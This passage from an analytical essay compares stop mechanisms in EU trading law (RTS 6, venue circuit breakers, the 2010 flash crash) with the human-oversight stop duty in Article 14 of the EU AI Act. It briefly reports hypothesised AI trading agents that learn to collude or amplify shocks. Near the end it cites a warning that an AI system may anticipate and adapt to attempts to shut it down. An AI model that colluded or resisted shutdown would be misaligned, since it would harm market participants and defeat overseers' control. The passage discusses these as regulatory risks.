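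High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions, so they began selling too once they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Soon they were mostly trading with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The algorithm could not distinguish these trades from real demand, and the higher volume raised its target.

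| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell as well, and the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass more than 27,000 contracts among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm sells its last contracts |
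| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

By the time of the pause, orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. CME's system had detected that the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the system pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-mini more than six points, roughly half a percent. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Buyers had returned by the time trading resumed.

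Nobody had stopped the sell algorithm. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising. Its selling did far less harm once buyers had returned, so CME's pause worked without anyone identifying the algorithm.

### The shares that sold for a cent

Individual shares did not recover as soon as futures did. At many trading firms, automatic checks had paused the trading systems because prices had moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. They later told the regulators that they had considered whether their price data were wrong, how close they were to their risk limits, and whether their systems could handle the volume.

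They also worried that exchanges would cancel some of the day's trades. Suppose a firm buys shares that have become very cheap and sells futures against them. If the exchange later cancels the purchase, the firm still holds the futures position but has no shares to offset it.

Some firms quoted less favourable prices, some went back to trading a few shares by hand, and a significant number withdrew completely. This left only stub quotes in many order books, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Market makers used these quotes to meet their duty to quote continuously and never expected anyone to accept them. An investor who told a broker to sell at any price could now receive one cent a share.

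About 86 percent of securities fell by less than 10 percent from their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC. But in over 300 securities, as FOW reported, buyers and sellers traded at prices that differed from that level by more than 60 percent, and this happened to upwards of 20,000 orders. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. They let the others stand, so a seller who had received 59 percent less than the 2:40 price did not get the shares back.

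### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) replied the next day that the big seller had done nothing unusual. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the price hit bottom, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. CME also pointed out that other traders did not know the order's full size.

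These figures are compatible with the regulators' account. The algorithm followed the previous minute's volume, so its share of trading would have dropped below 9 percent while volume was surging. That share is also a poor measure of its influence, because the fast traders' trades with each other inflated the total. A better comparison excludes those trades. According to the September report, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who wanted to reduce their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, more than the difference, so without it the other investors' purchases and sales would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way.

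But a sale of this size does not normally crash the market, and prices were already fragile that afternoon. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

Another possible contributor emerged in April 2015, when the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader working from London. The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. It accused Sarao of spoofing, or placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute, to give a false impression of supply. By the CFTC's account, Sarao's program ran for more than two hours on the day of the crash but stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest fall. It could still have weakened the market beforehand.

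CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had both concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the September report, in which the selling began in futures and spread to shares.

Later academic work mostly examines why the market was so fragile. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash or change their usual way of trading as prices fell, but that their normal habit of quickly getting rid of positions made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, pointed to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that keeps prices in linked markets together. When arbitrageurs stop buying E-minis and selling the matching shares, sellers in Chicago lose access to buyers in New York. On either account, the crash could have happened without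 any trader's system being faulty.

### Why safe stops can add up to an unsafe one

Pausing is usually the right decision for a firm that doubts its data. If the firm makes up a tenth of the market, the other nine tenths can absorb the loss of its quotes. Pausing becomes a problem when other firms use similar data and limits, because they may all pause at once.

Suppose ten equally large firms quote prices for a share. With all ten quoting, the price falls 1 percent for every 1,000 shares that investors sell. With only five, it falls 2 percent. The table compares three sets of stopping rules as investors sell 7,000 shares:

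| When firms stop quoting | Price fall after 3,000 shares | Price fall after 7,000 shares | Firms still quoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 7% | 10 |
| Two at a 3% fall, two more at 6%, the others later | 3% | 8.7% | 6 |
| All ten at a 3% fall | 3% | No buyers left | 0 |

In the last row, each firm has a sensible limit, so a supervisor who inspected the firms one at a time would find nothing wrong. Staggered limits make the price fall slightly further than if no firm stopped trading, but they keep the market operating.

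Firms have little reason to keep trading when others leave. If nine of ten firms have left, the last has to buy everything that investors want to sell, in a falling market, with data it may not trust. A firm that expects others to leave therefore has reason to leave first. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without causing disorder, but a firm can only plan for the effect of its own exit because it does not know the limits at which its competitors will stop trading.

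Forbidding firms to stop would be worse, since some of them really would have faulty systems. MiFID II has a milder rule that requires some market makers to keep quoting prices, but under the Commission's detailed rules this duty lapses when trading is disorderly, which is when it would be most useful.

### How a circuit breaker differs from a kill function

A circuit breaker removes the incentive to leave the market first, because nobody can trade during the pause. Firms can check their data without having to buy in the meantime, and investors elsewhere have time to notice the low prices and place buy orders.

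| | Firm's kill function | Venue's circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | Someone at the firm, after deciding that there is an emergency | The venue's system, when the price moves too far |
| Whom it binds | The firm, or one of its algorithms, traders or clients | Everyone who trades the instrument on that venue |
| What it protects | The firm's money, and other traders from its faulty orders | The ability of buyers and sellers to find a reasonable price |
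| What happens to waiting orders | The firm cancels them | They usually stay, and traders can change or cancel them |
| What it has to detect | Which orders are suspect | Only the price movement |
| When trading resumes | When the firm decides | After a set time, often through an auction |

Neither of them closes out positions. A circuit breaker also leaves faulty algorithms running, so a router like Knight's would resume trading as soon as the pause ended. The pause would only have given its operators a few extra minutes.

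A circuit breaker responds only to price, so good news can trigger it too. On 9 April 2025, the announcement of a pause in US tariffs sent share prices sharply upward and set off several short halts in CME's stock index futures, according to the broker Interactive Brokers. CME calls the mechanism behind these halts velocity logic. It compares the highest and lowest prices within a very short window. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* distinguishes it from slower breakers, which limit price movement over a longer interval, usually an hour.

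### One venue or all of them

A pause on one venue may send orders to other venues. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Some market participants thought this had made matters worse, because impatient sellers went to venues with even fewer buyers. Others thought it had helped by giving buyers time to place orders in New York. The CFTC and SEC reported both views in their preliminary findings without choosing between them.

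The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole market, but they took effect only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10 percent, and it fell just over 9 percent. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms". Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The trial first covered shares in the S&P 500, then expanded in September to those in the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds, according to the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010).

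European law leaves more to the individual venue. Article 48(5) of MiFID II requires a venue to be able to temporarily halt or constrain trading if an instrument's price moves significantly within a short period, on that venue or a related market. The venue sets its own thresholds, which must suit the instrument's liquidity, how the market works and who uses it. Article 19 of RTS 7 requires the venue to test the mechanism and keep it working throughout trading hours.

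If a venue that matters for an instrument's liquidity halts trading, it must notify the authorities, who then consider whether other venues should halt too. This procedure is reasonable for a stoppage that lasts an hour, but the E-mini's final plunge took 15 seconds, too little time for authorities in several countries to coordinate. In a fast crash, European markets therefore depend on the venues' own circuit breakers tripping at about the same time.

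Parliament and the Council revised Article 48(5) in 2024 through Directive (EU) 2024/790. Venues must now also be able to halt trading in an emergency, even without a large price movement, and must publish the principles behind their main thresholds. If a venue fails to act when a price movement has caused disorder, the national authority can step in. The revised directive also required ESMA to draft binding principles for circuit breakers. ESMA included these in its proposed revision of RTS 7, but they do not create a single European circuit breaker.

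### Do pauses calm markets?

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best-known example cited in favour of circuit breakers. CME Group said it gave traders time to supply liquidity and so started the recovery. The timing fits, since the price fell fast until the pause and rose soon after. But one episode cannot show what would have happened without a pause, and CME was defending its own system. Many shares also reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had started to recover, so a pause in futures alone was not enough to protect them.

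In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, US shares fell fast enough to trip the market-wide circuit breakers on four days. By then, the breakers paused trading for 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Some of its members run the circuit breakers and may have an interest in defending them, but four halts provide better evidence than a single one would.

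The main argument against circuit breakers is that traders who see a halt coming will rush to sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how it can arise among rational investors. Those who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell earlier. In the model, prices are lower and more volatile near the threshold, and the market reaches it more often than it would without a circuit breaker.

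The effect appeared to occur in China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the rest of the day at 7 percent. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached them again within half an hour of the opening, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the circuit breaker had produced a magnet effect but was not the main cause of the fall.

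The design gave sellers a reason to hurry. Once trading resumed after the pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first, and trading stops for the day only after a 20 percent fall. A five-second pause is so short that it gives almost no one a reason to rush. China's experience is therefore strong evidence against closing the market soon after a first halt, but much weaker evidence against brief pauses. Chinese shares also kept falling that month after the rule ended, so investors had other reasons to sell.

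### AI agents that react alike

Traders in 2010 shared data and habits but ran different programs. AI traders might share more. Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, illustrated this concern with two imaginary neural-network traders. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors threats to the British financial system.

One of them, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys when it is cheap. If Val outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and to similar models. Markets become more efficient in normal times, but fewer traders remain who use a different approach. An unfamiliar event, or a tiny change in prices that a neural network misreads, could then make many of these models trade in the wrong direction at once. Hall compared this to the hedge fund LTCM, whose methods much of the industry imitated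 before the fund nearly collapsed in 1998.

The other, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do and profits from it. Flo might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so learn to amplify shocks. It might also learn to collude without anyone telling it to. Hall cited simulations by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI traders reached profits close to a cartel's in some environments, while the market became less liquid.

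Hall's remedies include extensive testing, training on the regulator's rule book, automatic stop limits and a kill switch in human hands. These would help against a single faulty model. But Hall also warned that when firms use similar stop-loss practices, they can produce correlated selling, as in past flash crashes. If every firm gives its AI trader the same tight limit, the result could be the outcome in the last row of the table above.

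AI traders are much more likely to stop all at once if their behaviour is correlated. Suppose each of ten AI traders has a 1 percent chance of stopping on a given day. If they are independent, the chance that all ten stop on the same day is 0.01 to the power of ten, which is practically zero. If all ten rely on one model that reacts to the same trigger, the chance is 1 percent, or two or three trading days a year. Real agents would fall in between, since firms give them different instructions, data and limits. Hall acknowledged that AI traders could be as varied as human ones, and expected correlation to rise only over the medium term.

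Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, extended the argument from single firms to the whole market in *Agents of change*. She told a conference in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. Regulators therefore also have to ask whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

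In November 2026 Hall returned to the subject, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The same month, the FPC said that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

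### Simulated markets and actual use

The Bank of England is testing these ideas with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Their experiment, Project Logos, puts agents based on large language models into a simulated market as portfolio managers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the work would focus on herding. The Bank of England announced the project while rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

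Breeden said the researchers want to know which features of an agent's design make it follow the others. They could, for example, give every agent the same model in one run and different models in the next, and compare how many sell after the same piece of news. They can also use the simulations to test remedies, such as building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Breeden reported no results. Even a clear finding might not hold in a real market, because a simulation lacks many of the people and rules that restrain real trading, and an agent may behave differently when no real money is at stake.

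So far, AI agents seem to do little trading on their own. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Eight months later, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November 2026 the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. However, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

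A survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October 2026, gives some figures. Business Quarter reported these shares among the financial firms that completed the full survey:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

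The survey covered financial services in general, so the 2 percent is not an estimate of autonomous trading. It is also a share of firms, and one large trading firm can affect a market more than a hundred small lenders can. Herding does not require broad autonomy either. Agents that may only sell shares within a set limit can still all sell at the same moment, and so can people who follow the same AI recommendation. The figures are good evidence that a crash driven by autonomous agents is unlikely today. They are weaker evidence about next year, and Breeden warned that the position could change quickly.

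If regulators want a market-wide safeguard, a circuit breaker would be easier to build than a kill switch aimed at AI. It reacts to the price, so it works the same way whether people, simple algorithms or AI agents are selling. To use a kill switch on one faulty AI model, that model's orders would first have to be identified. The flags showing which algorithm placed each order would not be enough, because fifty firms could each run a separately flagged algorithm on the same model.

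Even if regulators required every order to carry the model's name, cancelling all of that model's orders at once would remove fifty firms' quotes in the middle of a crisis. That could be justified if the orders were doing more damage than their absence would. The venue would still be wise to pause trading for everyone first, so that other firms have time to replace the missing quotes before anyone can sell into an empty order book.

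## The stop duty in the EU AI Act compared with the trading rules

RTS 6 and circuit breakers apply only to trading. For an AI system that screens job applicants or controls an insulin pump, the stop duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act classifies AI systems by risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the high-risk ones. Stopping the system is the last of five abilities the article lists, and the article sets no time limit for it.

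### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the article as it stood in July 2026, begins with the general requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system that rejects job applicants by itself therefore needs more oversight than one that ranks them for a recruiter to read.

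The people overseeing the system must be able to understand and monitor it, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly refuses a loan. A loan officer can override that one decision while the system keeps scoring other applicants, whereas stopping the system halts scoring for everyone.

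The power to reverse an output goes further than the powers RTS 6 gives a trading firm, because only the venue can reverse an executed trade. But reversing an output does not always reverse its effects. If a bank refuses a mortgage applicant in March and accepts them in June, they may have lost the house by then.

The stop duty has two qualifications. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the last item allows people to intervene "or" interrupt. A provider could therefore argue that its system needs some means of intervention but not a full stop. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, is not binding but reads the text more strictly. It treats the last item as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. This reading is better for a system that keeps acting without anyone's approval, because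 the required oversight increases with autonomy.

Article 14 requires people to review each decision in only one case, remote biometric identification. If a system identifies someone, for example from camera footage, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

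### Who builds the stop and who uses it

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the deployer's duties under Article 26. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the instructions for use, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

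Under the AI Act, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system relies on the manufacturer for a working stop function, and the manufacturer relies on the hospital to have someone on duty who is authorised to use it. Under RTS 6, the trading firm is responsible for both, even if it rents its algorithms.

The AI Act is clearer about the overseer's power than RTS 6, which lets risk staff challenge a trader but not necessarily overrule one. Under the AI Act, the person assigned to oversight must be technically able to interrupt the system and have the authority the task requires. A deployer would have difficulty defending a rule that made overseers ask a sales manager before stopping the system.

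According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer may also become a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose assistant to select job applicants may then have to build the stop function itself.

The draft guidelines also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

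### Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list

ESMA confirmed in its February 2026 briefing that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 14 does not apply to a system merely because it trades. This is true even if the system could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes. Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a law firm summary, gives the same interpretation of the briefing.

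The briefing also notes that a trading system that meets the Act's definition of an AI system must comply with the Act. The Act's requirements depend on the system's risk category, and many systems face few, so Article 14 does not necessarily apply. ESMA mentions that transparency duties may apply to trading systems intended to interact directly with people.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring but not trading. The European Commission describes the category as covering significant risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Trading is probably not listed because a faulty trading algorithm mainly threatens money and orderly markets.

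A bank may therefore have two stop duties, one under Article 14 of the AI Act for its loan-scoring system and one under RTS 6 for its share-trading algorithm. This could change, because the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it under certain conditions.

### The new dates

Article 14 has been law since August 2024, but no provider has to comply with it yet. The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties:

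| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. With the delay, the Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

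A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without a stop function until it significantly changes the design. This exemption matters more for a machine that stays in production for ten years than for software that changes often. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

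### The two regimes side by side

| | Trading rules (mainly RTS 6) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Any or all unexecuted orders, and separately the algorithm or trading system | The high-risk AI system |
| Who stops it | The firm's staff, or the venue in some cases | People assigned by the deployer, using measures that the provider built or specified |
| How fast | Alert within five seconds, cancellation "immediately", other action "as soon as possible" | No time limit for the halt |
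| Trigger | An emergency or alert, under a policy the firm has written in advance | The overseer's judgment; the deployer must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise |
| Automatic limits | Price, value, volume, messages, market and credit risk, and a throttle that disables the system | None specified |
| Attribution of actions | Every order traceable to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | Automatic logs of relevant events, with no general duty to label each action |
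| Condition after the stop | No disorderly trading, and arrangements for the remaining orders and positions | A "safe state", undefined |
| Testing | Yearly stress test at twice the recent peak, and yearly test of continuity plans | Provider tests the system before sale; no fixed yearly test of the stop |
| Supervisor's access to staff | Authorities can reach monitoring staff at all times | No equivalent; authorities can ask for documents and logs |

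The trading rules are less precise than the trading column suggests, since RTS 6 does not define an emergency or set a deadline for deciding to stop. A supervisor can still check whether a trading firm's alert appeared within five seconds, whereas Article 14 contains no comparable figure for an AI supervisor to check.

### What is a safe state?

A smart insulin pump, one of the examples in AESIA's guide, illustrates the problem. If a fault makes the pump deliver too much insulin, the patient is safest when delivery stops. But if the fault is only in the software that adjusts the dose, switching off the whole pump could leave the patient without insulin for hours, which can be fatal. A better stop would disable the automatic adjustment and return the pump to a fixed dose set by a doctor.

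The guide's other example is a system that grants social aid. Halting it prevents further wrong decisions but also stops decisions for families entitled to aid. The office reaches something like a safe state only if its staff can process urgent applications by hand.

The Act is right not to prescribe one safe state for every system, because the pump's safe state is a way of operating and the aid office's is a staffing arrangement. RTS 6 does not define disorderly trading either, but it requires firms to plan in writing for the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown. Article 14 does not similarly require anyone to identify what a halted system leaves unfinished and who will take over.

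This omission can make a stop function look better than it is. A manufacturer can test that the software stops when someone presses the button and record a pass without finding out whether the patient still receives insulin.

### Numbers need something to count

The missing time limit matters much more for fast systems than for slow ones. If the aid system decides six applications a minute and staff take ten minutes to stop it, they have 60 decisions to review and can still correct most of them, so "interrupt the system" is a workable instruction. It is a poor instruction for Knight's router, which at its average rate would have made about 890,000 executions in the same ten minutes.

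RTS 6 deals with this by adding controls that work without human action, such as the execution throttle. Article 14 neither prohibits nor requires an automatic stop.

A supervisor could argue that the general wording of Article 14 already requires automatic limits in some cases. If a system can do serious harm within two seconds, nobody can "effectively" oversee it with a button alone. Its provider would then need a limit that acts before a person can, because the measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. This seems the best reading of the article. A provider would probably reply that the article describes what people must be able to do, and that the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave the method open. Until a court decides, whether a provider adds the limit may depend on how cautious it is.

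It would have been hard to set the limit in the Act itself. RTS 6 can require a firm to cap order size, count executions and cancel one algorithm's orders because the order is a natural unit of action in trading. The AI Act, however, applies to systems that produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". One hundred outputs an hour might be far too many for a system that adjusts medication but very few for one that sorts applications.

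Without a unit of action, it is also harder to stop only part of a system. Article 14 allows an overseer to reverse a single output or halt the system, but provides for nothing in between. Suppose a recruitment system serves 40 employers and goes wrong for one of them. The overseer needs to halt its work for that employer and leave the other 39 alone, just as a trading firm can cancel one client's orders. Article 14 does not prevent a provider from building a selective stop, and the requirement that oversight suit the context of use may favour one, but RTS 6 explicitly requires trading firms to have one.

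### Do guidelines and standards supply the detail?

The Commission's guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk. They were a draft, open for comment until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Commission wrote that further guidelines would help providers and deployers comply with the requirements themselves. Its plans for 2026, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, include guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

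In the meantime, AESIA's guide recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its overseers notice them. This is close to the unannounced drill that a trading firm would need but that RTS 6 doesn't require. However, the guide's passage on the stop duty gives no reaction time, and testing whether people notice a mistake doesn't measure how long they take to halt the system.

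Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are more likely to fill the gap. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

In late 2025 the standards bodies were still planning a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but they have since divided it. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) that went out for comment in May covers logging. Human oversight has its own part, published in Germany on 7 August with a comment period until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

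The oversight draft addresses several gaps in Article 14. Its contents list, which DIN publishes for free, has headings for "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", "safe state transition" and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last is particularly relevant to fast systems, because Article 14 does not mention the possibility that nobody can intervene in time. The draft also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, which might suit the aid system but would have been useless at Knight.

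The clause on reaction time is in the part on risk management, next to one on identifying risk scenarios. This suggests that each provider would set a timeframe for its own system instead of meeting a common limit like the five-second alert, which would be sensible for a standard covering so many uses. However, a heading alone is weak evidence of what a clause requires, and the full draft costs at least €105.20.

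Even a demanding final standard would have less legal force than RTS 6, which trading firms must follow. An AI provider may ignore a harmonised standard and show in another way that its system meets the Act. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

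### Help from the rest of the AI Act

Other duties in the Act cover some of what Article 14 omits. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics it has defined in advance. A provider that took this seriously would estimate how much damage its system could do before anyone stopped it, but Article 9 does not specifically require that estimate.

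Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system. Logs are essential for working out what went wrong. But to stop one faulty part of a system, an overseer needs to know at once which actions came from it, and a general duty to log events does not guarantee that. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contributor's post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight of AI agents needs evidence for each action. Such evidence would make the logs more like the labels on trading orders.

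Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. A fail-safe plan could provide what the insulin pump needs, a fixed dose that takes over when the software stops. But under the Act, robustness solutions "may include" backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider can choose other means.

Recital 73 of the AI Act calls for constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. VDE writes that providers must build these in, which would be the nearest thing in the Act to a hard block, but a recital can guide the interpretation of an article and does not create a duty by itself.

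Under Article 26, a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system fulfils its duty to monitor the system by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. The legislators thus let a sector's own rules replace part of the general regime. But they did not extend RTS 6 to loan scoring, so a bank's credit system still does not need a message limit or execution throttle.

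### Should a general law contain limits and timings?

Defenders of the Act's approach can argue that Article 14 should be compared with Article 17 of MiFID II, because RTS 6 is a different kind of law. Article 17 left the kill switch and the timings to the technical standards. On this view, Article 14 is already more specific than Article 17 because it names the stop button, and the details should come from standards and sector laws.

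The EU has begun to do this for machinery. The Digital Omnibus largely removed AI in machines from the AI Act's direct scope and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Engineers can define a safe halt much more easily for an industrial press than for AI systems in general.

Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues favour a similar solution for finance in *Why Europe Needs a 'MiFID III' for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that adding investment services to the high-risk list would be too blunt, and that a revised MiFID should contain binding rules on AI. They also criticise MiFID II for having no binding rules on the design, explainability or traceability of AI models. The criticism is fair about how a model reaches its decisions, but RTS 6 does make the resulting orders traceable.

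Critics doubt that the Act's general duties will protect people. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter, questions the Act's whole regulatory architecture. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, does not reject the approach but notes that the Act is clear about its aims and less clear about the specific duties of those who use AI.

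The Citigroup and Knight cases suggest that people can stop a system but may be slow to realise they should. The claim that there is no evidence for human oversight therefore goes too far, but the cases support the narrower criticism that a stop button is inadequate for any system that can do unacceptable harm before a person reacts.

The need for a general law explains why Article 14 has no five-second rule, but not why it doesn't require providers to choose a limit of their own. RTS 6 requires each firm to set a maximum order size but lets the firm choose the size. The AI Act could similarly have required each provider to document how long a stop takes, how much harm the system can do in that time, and which automatic limit applies if the harm would be too great. The makers of an insulin pump and a recruitment system could both meet that requirement, though their numbers would be very different.

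The final oversight standard may require something of this kind. If it does not, a provider could sell a very fast system whose stop button works but always stops it too late. A supervisor who objected would have to rely mainly on the word "effectively".

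## Does the trading model carry over to AI agents?

The case for modelling AI stop duties on EU trading law rests on four premises:

1. Trading algorithms and AI agents both act too fast, or too often, for a person to approve each decision.
2. EU trading law replaced that approval with automatic limits, monitoring and a way to stop.
3. The replacement works.
4. AI agents share the conditions that make it work.

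If all four are true, a law on stopping AI agents should follow the trading rules.

### Who draws the comparison

Most people who apply the trading model to AI agents are writing about agents that trade, so it is hardly an analogy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, starts from the limits, kill switches and records that American and EU rules already require. It concludes that trading agents should work within explicit risk budgets and under independent monitoring. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing a broker's limits in a formal language, so that a gateway rejects any order that software cannot prove to be within them. Dempster, who works at the brokerage TradeStation, argues in *AI's Next Flash Crash* (2026) that brokers must change their controls before the market forces them to. Sarah Breeden's idea of market-wide guardrails, reported in Computer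 Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), also concerns financial markets.

A few authors draw on trading for ways to control AI more broadly. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses trading firms as a case study in how organisations can govern AI, because these firms combine limits that act within milliseconds with daily risk reviews and quarterly rule changes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American institute, suggests circuit breakers for military AI systems because these systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends circuit breakers where agents from many organisations interact.

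In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a conference on banking supervision, the economist Jón Danielsson (2025) objected that nobody can simply turn off AI systems that institutions depend on. He argued that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, that the AI systems of several institutions interact, and that a system may anticipate the attempt and adapt.

Most of these problems exist in trading too. EU law still requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms, but it also requires them to plan for the disruption a shutdown can cause. Trading venues have circuit breakers for harmful interactions between firms' systems. Adaptation is different, because neither Knight's router nor Citigroup's execution algorithm did anything to stay switched on.

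### Do agents act too fast for approval?

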